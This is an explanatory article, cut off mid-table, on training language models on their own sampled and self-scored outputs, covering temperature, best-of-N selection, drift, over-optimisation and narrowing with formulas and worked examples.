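# Training a language model on its own sampled and self-scored outputs: when it overfits and when it generalises

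## How does a model train on its own scored samples, and what would count as overfitting?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally learns to do this from text that people wrote. In a *self-training loop*, the model generates its own training text. It answers each of a set of tasks several times, scores its answers and trains on the high-scoring ones, and the updated model then repeats the process. People use these loops mostly because expert-written solutions are expensive and become harder to find as models approach the experts' level. The worry is that the model's answers may improve only according to its own scores.

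He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace the idea of training a model on its own outputs to earlier work on classifiers. Entropy minimisation (2004) pushes a classifier towards confident predictions on unlabelled examples, and pseudo-labelling (2013) treats confident guesses as true labels. The early landmark for reasoning in language models is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022), which had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, retrained the model on it and repeated. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) had a model critique and revise its own replies to harmful requests, then compare pairs of replies against roughly ten written principles. The comparisons trained a separate preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning,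 so human judgement about harm entered only through the principles. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used the model being trained as its own judge.

### One round of the loop

1. Choose the *seed tasks*. These are prompts or problems, and a purely self-scored loop needs no answers to them. People can write them, or the model can, as in Self-Instruct, a method that grows a long task list from a short human one.
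2. Sample N outputs for each task at a chosen temperature T.
3. Score every output.
4. Select. *Best-of-N* keeps the single highest scorer for each task. Other loops keep everything above a threshold, or pair a winner with a loser.
5. Train on the selection.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem at a temperature of 0.7, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. The cap prevented easy problems, which yield many correct solutions, from dominating the training set.

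Step 5 can be done in two ways. *Continual* training starts from the model that the last round produced. *Reinitialised* training returns to the original model each round and trains it on only the newest data. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, and *Better, Faster* (2026) describes a recent loop that restarts for the same reason.

### Sampling temperature

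At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the *logit* $z_i$. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, with the temperature as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
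| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the spread of the token probabilities but not their ranking. The spread matters in a training loop because selection can only pick from the samples drawn. In 16 draws, token C appears at least once with probability 23% at T = 0.5, 78% at T = 1 and 96% at T = 2. If the only correct solution starts with C, the low temperature will usually miss it, but if C is a typo, the high temperature will put typos in many of the samples. As T approaches zero, the model always takes the top token (*greedy decoding*) and all N samples are identical. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that no improvement is possible then, because there are no differences between samples to score.

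### Three kinds of self-score

The most flexible self-score comes from a *judge prompt*, which instructs the model to grade its own answer. Song and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10, and also the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct". These judgements are noisy, so Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, run the judge prompt several times on each answer. They label an answer good or bad only when a set share of the verdicts agree (60% in their basic run), and discard the rest.

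A *likelihood or confidence* score needs no second prompt, because the model's own token probabilities already contain it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build their theory of "sharpening" on the plainest version, the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the model. He et al. list several related measures, such as low average entropy per token, or the next-token distribution's distance from uniform. All of them reward confidence, whether or not it is justified.

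A *majority vote* takes the most common final answer among the N samples as the provisional label, then scores each sample 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. This works for a mathematics problem that ends in a number, but it hardly works for an essay because no two samples agree exactly.

### Loops that someone else marks

Many loops called self-improvement don't score themselves in this sense, because their scores depend on information from outside the model. Zelikman and colleagues compared final answers with an answer key. Singh and colleagues used a key for mathematics and test cases for code. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a loop that adds a program to the training set only if it passes a fixed execution check. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, checks programs with an exact interpreter for a small string-editing language.

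The term "self-improvement" can obscure whether a model scores its own outputs. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it by the absence of ongoing human labelling, and explicitly allow outside verifiers, reward models and even teacher models. That definition seems fine for engineers, but success with an answer key is weak evidence that self-scores work, because a purely self-scored loop can reward a confident wrong answer and a loop with a key can't.

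In the limiting case, the samples are not scored at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions, whether or not they were correct.

### Three kinds of update

*Fine-tuning on the winners* treats the selected answers as if an expert had written them. In the best-of-N version from Huang and colleagues, training looks for the model that maximises

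$$\sum_i \log \pi(y_i^{\text{best}} \mid x_i)$$

The losing samples play no further part, and neither does the margin by which they lost.

*Preference training* uses the losers too. Qi and colleagues apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ for the same task and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

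where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the new model back. Only the gap between the two terms counts. The winner can therefore become less likely than before, provided the loser falls further.

*Reinforcement learning with a penalty* maximises the average self-score minus a charge for moving away from an older model:

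$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The exact solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta)$, so a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.25$. The choice of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ matters over many rounds. Huang and colleagues use the base model, while Song and colleagues write the update with the previous round's model, which limits the distance moved in each round but not the total.

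### Three meanings of overfitting

In most of machine learning, overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. People who work on self-training loops use the word for at least three failures, and one can occur without the others.

Overfitting in the classical sense is *memorisation*, where the gap between accuracy on training tasks and accuracy on new tasks widens from round to round. Singh and colleagues saw this even with an outside checker. Accuracy on the training problems rose about linearly with the number of rounds, but gains on new mathematics problems were small after the first round, and accuracy on new programming problems fell in the second. They suspect the fall was due to the smaller programming set, which had 2,342 problems against 7,500 in mathematics.

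A similar gap can appear even when the weights don't change. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. Because the scores are noisy, such loops tend to keep rewrites that scored well by chance. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

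*Over-optimisation* means that the self-score rises while an independent judge's measure of quality stays flat or falls. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) describes the end state under majority-vote reward. The self-assessed reward rises to one, meaning that practically every sample agrees with the majority, while accuracy falls, so the run looks successful if only the reward is tracked.

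*Narrowing* is a loss of variety in the outputs. Ding notes that the same collapse often ends with the model giving one answer to every problem, which is easy to spot. Milder narrowing can go unnoticed while accuracy rises. The usual way to detect it is to measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and that after training it solves A in 90% and B never. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 27.5% to 45%. Pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, falls from about 98% to 50%, because the base model nearly always solves B at least once in that many attempts. A trained model that beats its base model at small k but trails it at large k suggests narrowing. In all four of Strozzi's training runs, the trained model led at pass@8, but the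 base model had overtaken it by pass@64. In the mathematics and programming loops of Singh and colleagues, however, the trained model stayed ahead at every k they tried.

*Genuine generalisation* is a gain on unseen tasks, as scored by a judge not used in training. The unseen tasks rule out memorisation, and the independent judge rules out over-optimisation. A model can meet both conditions and still have narrowed, so detecting narrowing also requires the pass@k test.

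Qi and colleagues ran a nearly clean trial of self-scored training using logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a group of people who each always lie or always tell the truth, and has exactly one solution. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people, without seeing solutions, and scored their own answers using a judge prompt. They were then tested on new puzzles with up to eight people, graded against an exact answer key. After one round of training, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, improved from 31.0% to 40.7% overall, and from 10.3% to 17.5% on puzzles with six to eight people, which were larger than any in training. Training with the answer key instead of self-scores raised the overall result to 46.6%, so self-scoring produced about 62% of the gain from true labels. The 1B model in the same family improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

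Even a trial like this needs careful interpretation. Song and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can score higher just by putting its answers in the format the benchmark expects, without changing the answers themselves.

### Where could an improvement come from?

Nothing in a purely self-scored loop comes from outside the model except the tasks. Why should it help at all? Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn this objection into a short proof. Let $X$ be the capability the model is meant to acquire, $P_t$ the model at round $t$, and $Q_t$ the data it generates. The data depend only on the model and random noise, and the next model depends only on the current one and its data:

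$$X \rightarrow P_t \rightarrow (P_t, Q_t) \rightarrow P_{t+1}$$

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another one (roughly, how much it reveals about the other). It follows that

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

Without an outside signal about $X$, no choice of temperature, score or training method gets around this. An answer key is such a signal. Tasks that people wrote probably are too, to a small degree, because what people choose to ask is a fact about the world.

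The proof is correct, but mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to use the information. The product of two large primes determines both factors, yet finding them may take longer than a lifetime. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the classical theory is misleading here because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games from the rules alone, without any human games. By the classical measure, it learned almost nothing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), though sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that a procedure with limited resources can come to use more of the information already present, even though the inequality holds. AlphaZero is an imperfect parallel, however, because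 the rules of a game determine who won. It supports the claim that computation can produce ability, but leaves open whether a model's scores of its own outputs can serve the same purpose as those rules.

One of the two remaining answers is that the loop brings out ability the model already has. Huang and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge". Finding the most likely answer can be intractable in the worst case, while computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy. The loop searches by drawing many samples and keeping the best, and training then stores the result so that a single attempt is enough later. Results from training on unscored samples fit this answer surprisingly well. On programming problems outside the training set, Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the best temperature setting they could find for the original model still fell 11.8 points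 short. Since the training used no outside solutions or scores, the model must in some sense have had the ability already, even though ordinary sampling didn't bring it out.

The other view is that training on self-scored samples only reinforces the model's existing habits. He and colleagues conclude that rewards based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its samples all push it towards whatever it favoured at the start, which helps only where its initial confidence goes with correctness and otherwise does harm. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, note that models that critique their own work have a similar limit, because internal feedback cannot fix an error that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

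In both answers, training shifts probability towards outputs that the model already scores highly. The answers differ on how often those outputs are actually good, which can vary between tasks, even for the same model.

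## Why does training on selected samples change the model at all?

Each round of the loop selects some of the model's samples and trains on them. In the ideal case, training on unselected samples leaves the model unchanged, so any change has to come from the selection, the sampling settings, or the noise and imperfect fitting of a real run.

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions with a bulleted list and 80% in plain prose. What happens to the 20% when we train the model on a selection of its own answers?

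### Training without selection

Let the model $\pi_t$ draw unlimited samples at T = 1 and keep all of them. Fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ with the lowest average loss on those samples, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}[\log \pi(y)] = H(\pi_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first part, the entropy of the old model, doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_t$. So the old model is already the best predictor of its own samples. In the two-style case the loss is $-0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.2$, so the lists stay at 20%. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets the same result as a special case of a general theory of retraining. *Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (2026) gives a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images.

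The result also holds for each token. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected update to the logits is proportional to the sampling distribution minus the training distribution, so it is zero when the two temperatures are equal. A single sample still changes the logits. If the three-token model from the temperature table (66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 1) draws B, B's logit rises in proportion to 0.755 and A's falls in proportion to 0.665. On average, draws of A and C cancel these changes. When the sampling temperature differs from the training temperature, the changes don't cancel.

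The gains Zhang and colleagues got from unscored programming solutions must therefore have come from something outside this ideal case, such as their sampling settings.

Real runs are not exactly neutral even at T = 1. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unfiltered answers with both temperatures fixed at 1. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, taken over pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32, rose from 38.2 to 44.6. I wouldn't draw much theory from that gap, because the training code departs from the derivation in small ways, such as using finite batches and averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), by contrast, training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers lowered its scores on two coding benchmarks, while training on answers that the same model had checked raised them.

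### Finite samples cause drift

Now let the training set hold only n answers, still unselected, and let the model fit them perfectly. The new frequency $p'$ of style A is simply its share of the n draws. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out what this does to rare words in text that models keep recycling, and the same formulas apply to a style:

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p, \qquad \text{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \Pr(\text{A is absent}) = (1-p)^n$$

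Style A's share stays at 0.20 on average over many runs, but it drifts within each run. It typically changes by about 0.07 per round when n = 30 and about 0.013 when n = 1,000. If the share drops to zero, it stays there because later rounds can't sample style A. Since the average can't move, style A must eventually take over in 20% of runs and vanish in the other 80%.

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is half the chance that two random answers differ in style, which makes it a simple measure of variety. Its expected value shrinks every round:

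$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(p') = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)p(1-p)$$

After 20 rounds, about 51% of the original variety remains with n = 30, and about 98% with n = 1,000. Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, in which a small population loses gene variants without any selection against them. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, checked the formula against simulation and trained networks. Among the networks, two small sequence generators spread some probability onto items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted.

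Drift is overfitting only in the sense that it narrows the model's outputs, since a loop without scores has nothing to over-optimise. Its effect on a behaviour depends on n, the number of samples in which that behaviour could appear. A habit that appears across all tasks, like list-making, can appear in any answer in the training set, so drift barely affects it. An unusual way of solving one problem can appear only in the answers to that problem, so drift affects it much more. An approach that the model uses 1% of the time has a 74% chance of being absent from a batch of 30 samples. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem. If the model learned about each problem only from that problem's own solutions, n = 10 would leave 12% of the variety after 20 rounds. The true loss is probably smaller, because the model also learns about each problem from the others.

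### What one round of selection does

Best-of-N changes the distribution that the model trains on, and the new distribution has an exact form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case where no two outputs tie:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a random sample from the old model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting $F^-(y)^N$, the probability that they all score strictly lower, leaves the probability that $y$ is the best.

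When each output is rare, as with long texts, selection multiplies an output's probability by about $N F(y)^{N-1}$. The top output becomes N times as likely. An output in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely at N = 4 and about 1/2,000 as likely at N = 16.

The usual measure of how far this moves the model is the divergence from the old model, which satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

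Researchers had long treated the right-hand side as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The gap can be large when there are few possible outcomes. In the two-style example with a judge that always picks a list over prose, the divergence never exceeds log 5 (about 1.61), while the bound grows without limit as N increases.

| | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
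| Upper bound on the divergence (natural log) | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Actual divergence, two styles, A always wins | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Share of style A after one round, A always wins | 59% | 97% |
| Highest possible win rate against the old model | 80% | 94% |

These numbers look modest partly because divergence is asymmetric and they measure it in only one direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence from the old model to the new distribution. This second bound, which matters more for narrowing, is $N - 1 - \log N$, or 1.6 at N = 4 and 12.2 at N = 16. The selected answers are not very unlikely under the old model, but many of the old model's answers have become extremely unlikely under the new distribution.

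The exact solution given earlier for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty multiplies each old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This *exponential tilt* depends on the size of each score, not only on the ranking that best-of-N uses. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the multiplier for best-of-N as $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the output's score percentile. This is also an exponential tilt, with $\log u$ as the score and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$.

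Both forms compound over rounds if the score stays fixed and the model fits the selected samples perfectly. After one round of best-of-N, the probability that a sample scores no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^N$. After two rounds it is $F(y)^{N^2}$, so two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and five rounds to best-of-1,024. With exponential tilts the exponents add, so $t$ rounds with the same penalty $\beta$, each starting from the previous model, are equivalent to one round with penalty $\beta/t$.

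### A small preference compounds

Judges are noisy, so give the example a noisy judge. The model draws two answers at random, compares them itself and trains on the winner. When the two answers differ in style, the list wins with probability q. The winner is a list if both answers are lists, or if only one is and it wins:

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

| Round | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
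|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.268 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.395 | 0.999 |

A judge with only a slight preference for lists, picking them 60% of the time, doubles their frequency in five rounds, makes them the majority by the eighth and takes them to about 94% by the twentieth. If the judge picks lists 52% of the time (q = 0.52), a bias that a casual test would probably miss, they reach half of all answers after about 35 rounds.

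The formula contains q but no term for quality, so it gives the same frequencies whether lists really are clearer and the loop has improved the model, or the judge only likes how lists look and the loop has over-optimised. The variety measure is no early warning either. It is highest at $p = 0.5$, so with q = 0.6 variety rises for the first seven rounds before it starts to fall.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a judge sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model trains only on the picks. With K = 2, this reduces to the two-style formula above. With more candidates, selection by the same noisy judge changes the model more each round. As K grows, the update approaches the exponential tilt, which multiplies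 the odds of a list by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ every round, so the share of lists reaches 27% after one round and 65% after five.

They also show that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by an amount at least proportional to the variance of $e^r$ among the model's outputs. Repeated selection reduces this variance to zero, and the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest score that it could reach at the start. Selection then stops changing the model because all its outputs score the same, as in the earlier case of identical samples.

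Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, find that any advantage in score, however small, is eventually enough for an output to displace the others, because a mixture of outputs is stable only if all of them have equal scores. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) presents the same fact as a risk. When training uses only selected samples, the average reward rises every round, but the outcome is unstable under small errors in the score. In the example, an error that moves q from 0.50 to 0.51 is enough to move the final share of lists from wherever it happened to be to 100%.

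A larger training set reduces random drift but makes the effect of the judge's bias more reliable. In the first round with q = 0.6, selection pushes the lists up by 0.032. With 30 winners in the training set, random variation is about 0.08, which is large enough to hide that push. With 1,000 winners, the variation shrinks to 0.013 and the push remains.

The preference can come from the random number generator instead of a judge, as Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* when they retrained small language models on their own text for three rounds. vLLM, a program for running language models, picks each token using one random number per vocabulary entry. If every request in a batch uses the same seed, they all get the same random numbers, which favour the same tokens. Training then makes those tokens slightly more probable, and if the next round reuses the seed, they are favoured again by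 a wider margin. The random numbers acted like a preference only when the seed was both shared across requests and reused across rounds. In StableLM-2-1.6B, this reduced the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed at 0.999. Sharing a seed within each round but changing it between rounds did little harm (0.98 to 0.955), as did giving each request its own seed and repeating those seeds every round.

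The separate-seed runs are also a fair, though imperfect, test of the no-change result. The temperature was 1, but the sampler cut off the least likely tokens and penalised repetition, and a filter kept half of the texts. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory of finite samples predicts. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, while their word variety stayed high.

Most of the evidence on selection itself comes from image generators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), airplanes, the class the judge favoured, made up a growing share of the generated images from round to round. Ferbach and colleagues used a classifier's confidence as the score, which is roughly like a model scoring its own outputs by confidence, and also saw biases emerge.

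The least realistic part of the example is that q stays fixed. In a self-scored loop the model is the judge, so training it on lists may also change how it rates lists. Wei and colleagues study a related case in which users come to like what the model shows them. In that case the option with the best initial score doesn't always win, because an option with a large enough lead in both frequency and preference becomes locked in. Whether a model's self-judgement shifts like this, and how large the whole effect is in language models, are empirical questions. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that traits mostly persisted or faded in plain fine-tuning and grew reliably only in continual preference training.

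### Data feedback loops

The way a model generates outputs can also favour some of them, even without a scoring step. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this when model outputs end up in later training data. They started with a dataset labelled by people. In each round, people labelled m new examples, the current model labelled k more, and a new model was trained on all the data collected so far.

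They illustrate this with photos of healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the photos are labelled "nurse". A classifier that maximises accuracy labels every new photo "nurse", so adding as many new photos as old ones raises the nurse share of the combined set from 67% to 83%. A model that samples labels at random in the proportions it learned is less accurate on each photo, but the share stays at 67%. This is the same no-change result, with labels as the outputs.

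Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the bias of the trained model stays within some error $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. They prove that the total amplification, over any number of rounds, is then at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With four model-labelled examples for each human-labelled one, the bias can grow to at most five times the initial error. The bound goes to infinity as the human share goes to zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a loop that trains only on its own outputs.

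They tested the bound in three settings.

- **Image classification.** Half of the images in the initial data showed dogs. With 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over the run, and with 50% it rose by 0.3. Image classifiers always output their top choice, but near the limits of their ability their errors tend to mirror the proportions in the training data, so they act somewhat like samplers.
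- **Labelling people's roles in photos.** In activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with mostly model-made labels and 95% with half. Activities with a male majority shifted the other way.
- **Text generation.** GPT-2 small completed sentences from a collection of toxic and harmless prompts, with 80% of the new data coming from the model. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likeliest tokens, 14.5% of the outputs were toxic at the start and at the end. With beam search, which hunts for the single most probable continuation, toxicity fell to 11.5%, further from the 23% in the human data. Repetition showed a larger difference. The average number of quotation marks, a crude sign of repetitive text, went from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which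 exceeded the bound.

Feedback enlarged whatever gap the first model had, and in the toxicity result that gap happened to be towards less toxic text.

As a remedy, they deliberately overfitted the beam-search model by fine-tuning it for five times as many steps, so that it nearly reproduced its training data. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8, but the share of memorised text rose from 11% to 25% and coherence fell. The extra training increased memorisation but reduced amplification, which is a good reason to distinguish the meanings of overfitting.

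The study is from 2023 and its language model is tiny by current standards. It also leaves out selection, which Taori and Hashimoto list as a limitation because people post the outputs they like. The main result has held up in theory, and Hardt's 2026 analysis extends it to language models that train each round on a fixed mixture of fresh human text and T = 1 samples. If the samples are not selected and make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the model's distance from the human distribution after t rounds is $\lambda^t$ times the initial distance. With 10% human text, about 12% of the initial distance remains after 20 rounds.

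In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B write biographies for 28 professions and trained it on them for five rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. When each biography began with a few words of human text, the gap between men and women in how well the model identified their professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on the paper's scale. It reached 15.8 after the first round, while a general knowledge score hardly changed, so the bias grew before the model visibly deteriorated. When the model instead wrote from three example biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, when the knowledge score had dropped to the level of guessing. No judge scored or selected the biographies, but they were sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours tokens the model already gave high probability.

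## What does sampling temperature do to the loop?

The model in the biography experiment sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which sharpens the output distribution slightly. In a loop, the sharpening accumulates, because each new model learns the sharpened distribution and the next round of sampling sharpens it again.

### Temperature compounds over rounds

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If nothing selects among the samples and the model fits them exactly, each round applies the power again:

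$$p_t(v) \propto p_0(v)^{1/T^{t}}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying one temperature and then another is equivalent to applying their product once. Repeating this, t rounds at temperature T are equivalent to one round at $T^t$.

Suppose option A has probability 80% and option B has 20%. One round at T = 0.8 raises the odds of A over B from 4:1 to $4^{1.25}$:1, or about 5.7:1.

| Round | A at T = 0.8 | A at T = 1 | A at T = 1.2 |
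|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 80% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 80% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 80% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 80% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 99.9998% | 80% | 55.6% |

After ten rounds at temperature 0.8, B appears about once in 400,000 samples. Five rounds at 0.9, as in the biography experiment, have the same effect as one round at 0.59 and would raise A's probability to 91%.

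A low temperature therefore narrows the model's outputs even when no judge prefers any of them. It increases the probability of whichever option was already most likely, good or bad. Reinitialising the model before training doesn't prevent this if the latest model still generates the samples, because the sharpening is in the data. The formula is exact only for a choice that depends on a single token, and real training fits its samples imperfectly, so actual loops are less predictable.

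Experiments with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself, show similar feedback. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the teacher is the student plus extra information about the task, so the next teacher also loses any variety that the student loses. This feedback made the model's entropy collapse under one common training objective (reverse KL divergence), while other settings kept it stable. The decline can be hard to see from step to step. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), single steps of repeated self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised or lowered entropy at random, but the long-run trend was downward.

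Repeatedly training a model towards a higher temperature can raise its entropy abruptly. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, trained models towards their own T = 1.2 distributions, which they recomputed at every step. When they started from models whose output distributions reinforcement learning had severely narrowed, entropy rose slowly for about nine steps and then jumped, while accuracy held steady. They attribute the jump to some unlikely lines of reasoning becoming probable enough to appear in the samples, each leading into text that the model had rarely produced. In models that started with higher entropy, the target quickly approached a uniform distribution and entropy grew uncontrollably within a few steps.

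### Variety against errors

T = 1.2 does more harm with a real vocabulary than in the 80/20 example, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given position. Suppose the right token has probability 99% and the other 1% is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong ones. One round at T = 1.2 raises the wrong tokens' share to 6.4%, and three rounds raise it to 56%. One round at T = 0.8 cuts it to 0.06%. If a program has 100 such positions, the chance of getting them all right after one round is 37% at T = 1, 94% at T = 0.8 and about 0.1% at T = 1.2.

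Sampling at a high temperature can still help, because selection needs different answers to choose from and a search over many samples can succeed even if most of them are wrong. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 60% and raises it on a hard one from 1% to 3%. With one sample each, the average success rate falls from 45.5% to 31.5%. With 64 samples each, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, while the chance of solving the hard one rises from 47% to 86%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses this argument to explain why the best temperature rises with N in best-of-N.

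*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) derives the best possible mixture of temperatures and finds that it usually adds little to a single temperature tuned for the number of samples, even though different problems may suit different temperatures. The best temperature can shift as the model trains. Meta's engineers saw this with Llama 2 in 2023 and readjusted the temperature during training.

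When the self-score is a majority vote, temperature affects the score as well as the samples. Near T = 0 the samples are nearly identical, so the vote adds almost nothing to a single answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that as the temperature rises, single answers become less accurate while the majority answer from many samples becomes more accurate, often peaking near T = 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature is lower.

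A judge prompt or a confidence score doesn't have that advantage. A higher temperature gives it more good answers to find, but also more wrong ones to reject, and any wrong answer it accepts goes into the training set.

### Self-distillation without any score

Isolating the effect of temperature requires a loop with no selection. Zhang and colleagues came close in their simple self-distillation experiments by training models on the models' own unchecked programming solutions, but they also used *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

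They tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from February to May 2025. The "thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Training T | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
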